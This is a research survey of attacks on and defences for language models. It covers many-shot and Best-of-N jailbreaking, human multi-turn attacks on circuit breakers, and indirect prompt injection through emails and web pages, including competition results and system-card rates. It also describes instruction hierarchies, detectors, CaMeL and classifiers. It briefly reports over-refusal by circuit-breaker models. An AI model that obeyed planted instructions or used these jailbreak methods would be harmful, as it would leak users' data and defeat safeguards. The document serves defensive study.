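UK AISI and CAISI measured the gap in hacking ability in July 2026. They gave models a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. The testers had to switch off the American models' outer safeguards to get these results, whereas K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

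So a hacker who switched to K3 would have lost a lot of ability, but perhaps not for long. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap persists, good safeguards on a closed model keep its abilities from most attackers only until an open model catches up. Moonshot's cuts can extend the delay only if other developers make them too, and by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model was already better at hacking than K3.

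Attackers may not need to switch from closed models to open-weight ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models varies more than a hundredfold, so an attacker who is stopped by one company can try another company's model.

There is little direct evidence that attackers move from closed models to open ones. The attacker behind "Alex" in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, which is consistent with the argument, but it is one case. Many others in those logs stayed with commercial assistants because a simple pretext was enough. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts show that many attackers were still using a closed model in early 2026. We can't tell from them how many had left, because nobody has records of people running models privately. If misuse of Claude fell next year, attackers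 might have given up, moved to open models or become better at hiding. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same attackers before and after a closed model's safeguards improved.

The size of the best open models may slow the movement. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of an H200, the chip O'Brien's team used. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model. A hosting company can put a filter in front of the model and close a customer's account, although it can't restore a stripped model's refusals.

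## From 2024: longer inputs, longer conversations and more attempts

Attackers who can't alter a closed model can still send it more text. In 2024, researchers measured what attackers gain from longer prompts, repeated attempts and longer conversations. These methods take little skill, and attackers can pay for more of each. Success rates rise so regularly with prompt length and number of attempts that researchers could fit curves to them. The evidence on conversations is less precise because the main studies compared them with single prompts and didn't measure success turn by turn.

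### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. During 2023, the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels. In April 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that attackers could exploit these longer windows. The attack fills a prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real request at the end.

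The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples, but it worked consistently with 256. On a test of yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral give the undesirable answers.

The examples didn't have to match the subject of the request, as long as they were varied. For requests involving deception, examples from all the other categories worked about as well as the standard attack, while examples about discrimination alone failed. An attacker could therefore use the method without knowing anything about the dangerous subject. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might be a universal jailbreak.

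They found that the attack's effect follows a power law:

−log P(harmful answer) = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

The left side is an average over many requests, and it falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. *n* is the number of examples, *C* reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is to begin with, α is how quickly the model learns from the examples, and *K* is the left side's lower limit. If *K* is zero, the relationship plots as a straight line on two logarithmic axes.

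Harmless tasks such as trivia questions gave similar curves, so the attack probably uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. That makes the attack hard to prevent without damaging a useful ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples, so the attack needed fewer of them.

### What safety training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary safety training and then during training on the attack itself. Both kinds of training raised *C* but left α almost unchanged. The trained model was less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained few examples, but each further example still had its usual effect.

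In an invented example, the harmful answer is a single word, *K* is zero, *C* is 5 and α is 0.5. An attacker would need about 52 examples to make the answer 50% likely. If training doubled *C*, the attacker would need 208, a small obstacle when context windows have grown 2,500-fold in a year. If training instead halved α, the attacker would need about 2,700. This difference is why Anil and colleagues wanted a defence that lowers α.

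Changing the prompt worked better than training. Putting a written warning before and after an attack with 205 examples cut its success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals at the start cut it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet tested whether the warning made the model worse at ordinary tasks. According to McKay's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows*, Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing and had already added some defences to its own systems.

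*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reported that a single safety example at the end of the prompt substantially reduced the attack's success. According to the paper, the harmful examples gradually move the model's internal activity away from the region associated with refusal, and the safety example counteracts this. Anil and colleagues put their refusals at the start, so position may matter a great deal, although the two studies used different models and tests.

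*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) presents a related theory that treats the examples as evidence. In this theory, the model starts with a bias towards safe behaviour, which each harmful example weakens and each harmless one restores. Similar examples have less effect because they repeat the same evidence, which would explain why Anil's attack needed varied examples.

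### Paying for more attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) showed how effective persistence alone could be. The program made small random changes to a harmful request and kept sending new versions until the model answered or it reached a limit of 10,000 attempts for text. It needed no access to the model's parameters and didn't use failed attempts to choose later ones. This was the only attack from 2024 or 2025 in the survey by Xu and colleagues that didn't belong to an already known type.

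The test used 159 harmful requests, and people checked every answer that the automatic judge flagged. An answer counted if it contained relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete. Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rates with another power law:

−log(attack success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

*N* is the number of attempts per request. The value of *a* sets how hard the model is to jailbreak at first, and *b* sets how quickly further attempts help. The fitted *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied widely.

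For example, the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41.2% after 100 attempts and 62.7% after 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.887 and 0.467, so ten times as many attempts divided the left side of the formula by 1.90, which gives *b* = 0.279 and *a* = 3.20. Dividing by 1.90 again gives 0.246 for 10,000 attempts, or a success rate of 78.2%, compared with the 78.0% that Hughes and colleagues measured.

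The same calculation works well for the other five commercial models in the test:

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000, from the curve | 10,000, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
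| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 50.8% | 49.7% |

These matches are closer than a real forecast would be, because the rates for 100 and 1,000 attempts are averages calculated from the full run, which includes later attempts. When Hughes and colleagues forecast from 1,000 attempts alone, they missed the final rate by 4.6 percentage points on average across text, images and audio. The error was 3.3 points for text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.0 for GPT-4o.

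Their forecasts were usually too low for the models that proved easiest to jailbreak, partly because the method assigned zero chance of success to any request that had failed 1,000 times. Giving those requests a small chance of success cut the two errors to 0.9 and 3.3 points. But with the same correction, the forecast success rate for image attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 32 points too high.

More attempts bring diminishing returns. In the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per request raised the cost from $13.52 to $1,352 but less than doubled the success rate. An attacker who needs only one answer might still find the extra attempts worthwhile, unless the provider noticed thousands of garbled versions of the same question.

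### Why persistence works, and how far to trust the curve

For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. But a test set mixes requests that succeed one time in ten with others that succeed one time in 10,000. The easy ones succeed early, and each tenfold increase in attempts adds some of the harder ones, so the overall success rate climbs slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of attempts needed was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Most models were also vulnerable to the same requests, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

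The attack succeeded more through luck than by finding reliable prompts. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at the usual randomness setting, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time. Someone who copied one would often have to start searching again, unlike someone who copied a DAN prompt.

The attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate for *N* attempts means little if the prompt and the model's response are the same each time. In Hughes's tests, sending an unaltered request 500 times with randomness set to zero barely helped against most models. On the three models compared, 500 attempts with normal randomness and altered text succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as 500 unaltered ones.

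*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the curve becomes exponential at very large numbers of attempts, and the paper attributes this change to the limited size of the test sets. That is plausible, since only a few hard requests remain near the end of a test of 159 requests, and they determine the shape of the curve. The dispute matters little for a forecast from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, where the errors are known, but much more for a forecast to a million or for a developer trying to estimate rare failures before deployment.

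Attackers can also combine the two attacks that follow power laws. By late 2024, a prompt with 100 harmful examples, used alone, worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding it to Best-of-N reduced the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. A developer who tested the two attacks separately would have badly underestimated the danger. The smaller number of attempts is also much easier to hide from account monitoring.

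### How circuit breakers work

Safety training mostly teaches a model to begin with a refusal, so an attacker who gets past the beginning may meet little further resistance. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes circuit breakers, which are meant to interrupt a harmful answer even after it has started. Andy Zou also led the work that introduced GCG.

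The method uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to lower this loss:

loss = *c*₁ × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) + *c*₂ × ‖*r* − *r*′‖

Here *h* is the original model's internal activity on harmful text, and *h*′ is the new model's. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so the first term pushes the new model away from the activity that used to produce harmful answers. The corresponding patterns on ordinary text are *r* and *r*′, which the second term keeps close together. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally.

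When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its internal activity no longer supports a coherent continuation, so it often produces gibberish. Zou and colleagues expected this to work against unfamiliar attacks because the developer has to cover only the kinds of harmful output, not every prompt that could lead to them.

In the first results, the average success rate on Llama 3 8B across ten tests, most of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on standard tests of ability. GCG's rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. Cygnet, a version with further controls on its internal activity, had a rate of zero in every test except one that required direct access to the model's inner workings.

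### People against the same defences

Two months later, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, in which people attacked these models in conversation. The researchers hired experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested several leading models before release. Up to three red-teamers worked on each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had at most 30 minutes per request and saw only an ordinary chat window. A person and GPT-4o both had to confirm each success.

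Li and colleagues tested four defences, all on versions of Llama 3 8B. Two were circuit breakers and Cygnet. The others were latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, and DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse even partway through an answer.

| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | People in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
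| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated result for Cygnet comes from its developers' own tests, so the two figures in that row aren't strictly comparable. Even so, Cygnet looked safer than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks but was easier for people to break. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

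About 92% of the successful attacks needed more than one turn. In some, each message looked harmless but the conversation as a whole made a harmful request. Others used familiar cover stories or disguised the wording. The red-teamers noticed that the circuit-breaker model reacted to particular terms, so they avoided them. One red-teamer complained that the model's zero tolerance "destroys all legitimate user requests surrounding the topic", a problem that standard ability tests may not detect.

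The study doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the conversations. People had more turns than the automated attacks, but they were also inventive, could adjust the model's randomness and sometimes had a colleague try again. Li and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as one-to-one. Researchers could separate these effects by limiting the same red-teamers to a single prompt.

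Best-of-N broke the circuit-breaker model on 52% of requests without using long conversations, almost the same rate as Li's red-teamers achieved on a different set of requests. The defence's weakness was therefore not limited to long conversations, and the original tests overstated its strength because their attacks stopped too soon. Hughes and colleagues also broke Cygnet on 67% of requests after adjusting its instructions. In 90% of the answers flagged as harmful, the circuit breaker did eventually trip, but only after the model had provided some harmful information.

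### Single prompts and conversations in 2026

Recent commercial models are still more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single prompts, but the size of the gap varies widely between models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, using about 2,000 single adversarial prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of single prompts and 11.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. The rates were 2.7% and 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and 18.1% and 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

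Some models, including all three of Amazon's Nova models, had lower attack success rates in conversation. The rate was almost 35 points lower for Nova Lite, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversational rate of any model, 7.9%. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 points in one direction or the other, so a developer can't estimate one from the other by adding a fixed amount.

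The two tests used different attacks, so the gaps don't show the effect of extra turns alone. The single prompts already used tricks such as impersonation and paraphrasing, and the conversations had their own strategies. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might have. In Hagendorff's experiment, which used the same goals in both conditions, conversations were also far more effective on most models.

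### Thinking time as a defence

Defenders can also use more computation. A developer can train a reasoning model to use some of its reasoning time to consider its safety policy, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment and used for its o1 models. The model learns what the policy contains and how to apply it, rather than learning only from examples of refusals. This might help it handle requests disguised in unfamiliar ways, because it can work out what the user is asking before deciding whether to help.

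*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether longer thinking made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without extra training against the attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to produce a wrong answer. One attack was a version of many-shot jailbreaking with prompts of different lengths. In many of these tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model spent longer thinking. However, a little thinking sometimes helped the attacker, because the model needed it to follow the attacker's instructions.

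More thinking helped much less with requests that a safety policy might or might not allow. An attacking model given 25 attempts could often word a request so that answering it was not clearly a violation, and more thinking did not reliably prevent this. Longer thinking can help a model apply a rule, but it can't settle what a vague rule means. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, but even people disagree about how much general information on plagiarism amounts to help with cheating.

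Smaller open models showed the same pattern. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied how long 12 models thought, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more thinking, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests changed little, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it thought.

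Cisco's results look more encouraging, since turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 points. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because turning reasoning on is a bigger change than giving a reasoning model more time, and the two versions may differ in other ways. The finding also rests on a single comparison. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that the benefit of extra thinking depends on how robust a model already is. A model that reads images gained little until the researchers trained its image-processing part to resist attacks.

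Longer thinking can be a disadvantage if the attacker can read it, as with open-weight models and some commercial ones. If each token has a small chance *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one does so in *L* tokens is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning did contain more unsafe material. When they judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40% as the reasoning got longer. Hiding the reasoning helps, but they warn that attackers can sometimes trick a model into revealing it.

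Attackers can also try to make the model think less. Zaremba and colleagues tested one such attack, and suggested that a different attack might make the model waste its time on unproductive thoughts. A provider that relies on this defence therefore has to stop users from reducing the thinking, and it also has to pay for the extra computation on ordinary requests as well as on attacks.

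## From 2024: instructions hidden in what agents read

Prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in what a model reads, became much more dangerous once models could use tools. An agent can read mail, browse the web, edit files or make payments for its user. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the model reads the whole context again before choosing its next step. The agent repeats this cycle as it works. If a result is a web page or an email, a stranger's words enter the same context as the user's request, and the model may follow instructions in them that harm the user.

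The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for an assistant to forward the last month of internal messages. Someone could send it to a thousand inboxes, and any assistant that followed the instructions while summarising the email would leak those messages. Browser agents are especially exposed because, as Anthropic points out, every page, advertisement and script they load can carry instructions, and they can click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

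### The warning of February 2023

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described this problem before agents were common. Since 2022, people had mostly injected prompts into chatbots they were using themselves. Greshake and colleagues instead put prompts in material that someone else's model would retrieve, and compared processing such text to running a stranger's code.

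Before Bing Chat or ChatGPT's plugins came out, the researchers built mock assistants as a guess at future products. These could search, send email, look up contacts and store notes, with prepared content in place of real systems. When Bing Chat arrived, they tested it too. A hidden comment on a web page made it coax a user into giving a name, then offer a link that would send the name to the attacker. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but similar text from a web page got through. The researchers gave no success rates for these demonstrations, and one, on a code-completion tool, worked much less well inside larger programs.

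Several of their predictions have come true:

- **Data theft through email assistants.** In June 2025, Aim Labs disclosed a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot give up data. Microsoft had already fixed it and knew of no customers harmed.
- **Instructions that persist in memory.** Greshake's mock assistant saved part of an injection in its notes and reinfected itself in a later session. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, did something similar to Google's Gemini in early 2025. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes hidden web text that an agent stores as a fact and trusts weeks later, in unrelated tasks.
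- **Use by criminals.** Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes criminals building tools for the purpose. Finding the emails and tools shows that attackers are trying, but not how often they succeed.
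- **Worms.** Greshake's mock email assistant forwarded an injection to the user's contacts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cite a 2024 study of worms that spread between agents, which is still research and not an outbreak.

This was an unusually good forecast. Greshake and colleagues named the targets and the mechanism, although they gave no dates or success rates. They made the forecast by looking at products that companies were about to build and asking what untrusted text would reach the model and what the model would be able to do with it. Anyone could do the same whenever a developer announces a new tool.

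### From a fixed test to public competitions

AgentDojo (2024), an early benchmark, tests whether tool-using agents follow instructions hidden in the data they handle. Researchers still use it to compare defences. It doesn't cover coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that fixed tests become outdated quickly. Adaptive attacks have since beaten defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero.

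Competitions pay people to find new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. They could attack in the chat or plant instructions in third-party data. They caused more than 62,000 policy violations, and every model failed repeatedly.

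| Violation | Direct chat | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | – |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These are shares of sessions, and a session could include many attempts. The overall rate per attempt was about 3.4%. Planted instructions worked best at getting the model to take actions it shouldn't, which is also where agents differ most from chatbots.

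The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One query was enough to cause a violation in 20–60% of the settings, depending on the model, and ten queries raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on less robust ones. A model's size, general ability and thinking time were poor predictors of its resistance.

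A follow-up in late 2025, reported by Dziemian and colleagues, allowed only attacks that used planted instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also showed the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

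Opus 4.5 was very hard to break in most scenarios and easier to break in the rest. It faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or some 320 in each. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but that happened in only 35%. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also worked best on the other models, succeeding 44–81% of the time on each. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

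The success rate per attempt can understate how dangerous an attack is. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker could fail hundreds of times in private, on their own copy of an assistant, and then send other users the version that worked. But the rate may also overstate the danger, because competitors saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which an outsider seldom would.

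Gray Swan has repeated this competition through 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also started a bug bounty on production agents, which should give results closer to real use.

### Success rates in the 2026 system cards

Some developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in one coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In May, VentureBeat reported that attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder later reported that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129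 browser scenarios.

Anthropic's September card shows how much such numbers depend on the attacker. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The rates below are per attempt, with the model's thinking switched on.

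| Model | Coding, older attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, detectors on | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 0.3% | 0% |

Opus 5 went from 2.7% to 90.9% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test, because real attackers rarely know the target so well or get 200 attempts without being noticed. The browser results may instead understate the risk, because red-teamers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic replayed them on its newer models. A zero there means that the old attacks no longer work, but attacks developed against the newest model might.

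In the Fable 5.1 coding tests, a safeguard against hacking made attacks through hidden instructions more likely to succeed. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic passes it to the older Opus 4.8, and this happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, which implies that attacks succeeded in roughly nine in ten of the requests it received. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but these may have been easier to resist because they hadn't looked like hacking.

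Gray Swan's benchmark, which replays attacks from its competitions, allows a slightly fairer comparison between companies. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a nearly identical number of attacks. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53%. Results on this benchmark also change over time. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% in the version The Decoder reported and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added newer attacks and Anthropic had begun to count answers from the older fallback models.

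### Training models to rank instructions by source

One defence is to teach the model to rank instructions by their source, which OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. The developer's rules come first and the user's requests second. Text returned by a tool has no authority of its own, so the model should treat it as information. AI companies train this behaviour by creating conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher one and rewarding the model for obeying the higher one.

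OpenAI has automated much of the work. It built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and uses its attacks to train other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play. GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to about 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts to override developers' rules through user messages, but followed 3.77% of instructions planted in tool results. Astra followed 0.21% of the planted instructions, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement was about threefold. The two tests count success differently, but part of the gap may be because Astra trained against the kind of attacker OpenAI's test uses.

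Planted instructions are probably harder to resist because they can look like part of the job. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios, an agent is sorting email, which routinely involves marking messages as read, and the injected instruction is to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

The same overlap is why making an agent resistant to these attacks can make it less useful. A coding agent has to follow a software project's setup guide, which is a file written by strangers. A model trained to ignore every instruction it finds in a file couldn't do the work. OpenAI therefore trains its models to resist injected instructions and finish legitimate tasks at the same time. This training makes resistance a strong habit but doesn't guarantee it. The labels that mark who is speaking are themselves tokens, and participants in the 2025 competition often succeeded by imitating them.

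### Detectors

A company can also add detectors around the model. Anthropic runs detectors it calls probes on tool results before the model acts on them, to flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In its "auto mode", a second classifier checks the model's actions before they run and blocks dangerous ones. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the misses were independent, one attack in a hundred would get past both, but if the same attacks fooled both layers, it could still be one in ten.

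The probes helped some models far more than others. They cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate by about 80% on Opus 5 but by only 19% on Sonnet 5, so adding them changed which model was most robust. Their main drawback is false alarms, each of which can interrupt a legitimate task.

Microsoft uses a similar mix of defences. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the company sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt, a technique called spotlighting, and runs a detector called Prompt Shields. It has also developed FIDES, which controls where information can flow and is meant to block injections with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

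### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL (2025) is the best-known design of this last kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classifies it as a "dual LLM" system, which divides the work between two language models. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program.

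That software also keeps track of where each value came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how it labels data by origin and checks the labels before each tool call. In a system of this type, anything computed from several inputs inherits all their labels:

labels(*f*(*x*, *y*)) = labels(*x*) ∪ labels(*y*)

A tool runs only if its policy accepts the labels on everything passed to it.

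Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to the address in a colleague's note. The plan has two steps, extracting the address and sending the contract. Hidden text in the note can't add a third step that forwards the user's other mail, because the model that wrote the plan never saw the note. The hidden text could still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. But that address carries the label "from the note", and if the policy allows contracts to be sent only to the user's contacts, the software asks the user before sending. An ordinary sandbox, which only limits the tools an agent may use, would let the email through because sending email is allowed.

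In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, restricting the agent to certain tools, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. The loss should be larger when the agent can't plan until it has read something, as with "deal with whatever this email asks for". Somebody also has to write the policies, and a strict policy means more interruptions for the user.

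The design also has technical gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues against writing plans in Python, even a restricted form, because features such as its error handling make it hard to prove where information can go, and recommends a simpler language built for security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines multi-agent systems, where an injection stored in a database can pass from one agent to another.

### The leaks of August 2026

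Two widely used assistants leaked data to researchers in the same week of August 2026. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Adversa used disguised instructions on a web page to make xAI's Grok send a user's chats and other personal information to an outside server when asked to summarise the page. Arntz's *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) reports that location data was also at risk. A few days earlier, a similar attack had made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password. The technique used on Grok also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini.

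xAI had heard about the Grok flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data when the story came out on 20 August, at least seven weeks later.

Scanners missed the instructions because they check text in the form it arrives in, and the model could undo the disguise afterwards. Greshake and colleagues had warned about this in 2023. A detector would have to understand everything the model can, a problem Wei and colleagues had raised about jailbreak filters. A rule about where data may go doesn't have this weakness. If an assistant can't send private data to an address that came from a web page, it doesn't matter how the page hid the request.

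### Whether the weakness can be removed

Many security specialists think prompt injection will never be fully fixed inside the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained why in December 2025 by comparing it with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects something else, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and has to infer which is which. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be completely solved.

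The 2026 results fit this view. Training has made successful attacks much rarer, but a stronger attacker still succeeded in nearly every coding scenario. A separate channel might not be enough either, because the difference between data and instructions often depends on what the user wants. For example, a setup guide is data when the user asks for a summary, but the agent needs to follow it when the user asks it to install the program.

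Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their competition that a system can be safe even if its model is sometimes fooled. They call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. Banks similarly limit what one employee can do alone, because any employee might fall for a scam.

Both views can be right, since one is about the model and the other is about the software around it. The practical disagreement is over how much an agent can still do once it is contained. An agent that files expenses needs few tools and follows nearly the same steps every time, so strict rules barely limit its usefulness. Coding and browsing agents are harder to contain because users want them to read unfamiliar material and change their plans in response. Containment is also better at preventing harmful actions than false answers. An assistant under CaMeL's rules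 could still give its user a false summary of a web page because of instructions hidden in the page, one of the attacks that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on Bing Chat.

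## From 2025: classifiers and the rising cost of an attack

When the harm is in the answer itself, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, limiting what an AI agent can do doesn't help, and the developer has to keep the answer from reaching the user. By early 2025, attackers had found so many ways around safety training that Anthropic was building safeguard classifiers for both Claude's inputs and its outputs. Attackers have beaten these classifiers too, but it took far more work than writing DAN. Researchers have therefore begun to measure a model's security by how much effort it takes to break.

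### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a written list of rules, called a constitution, about what the model may and may not discuss. Under the rules on chemical weapons, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The constitution includes permitted subjects so that the classifiers don't block everything that sounds like chemistry.

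A model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and has an attacking model add more. It trains two classifiers on the results and a large set of ordinary conversations. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and train new classifiers without retraining Claude.

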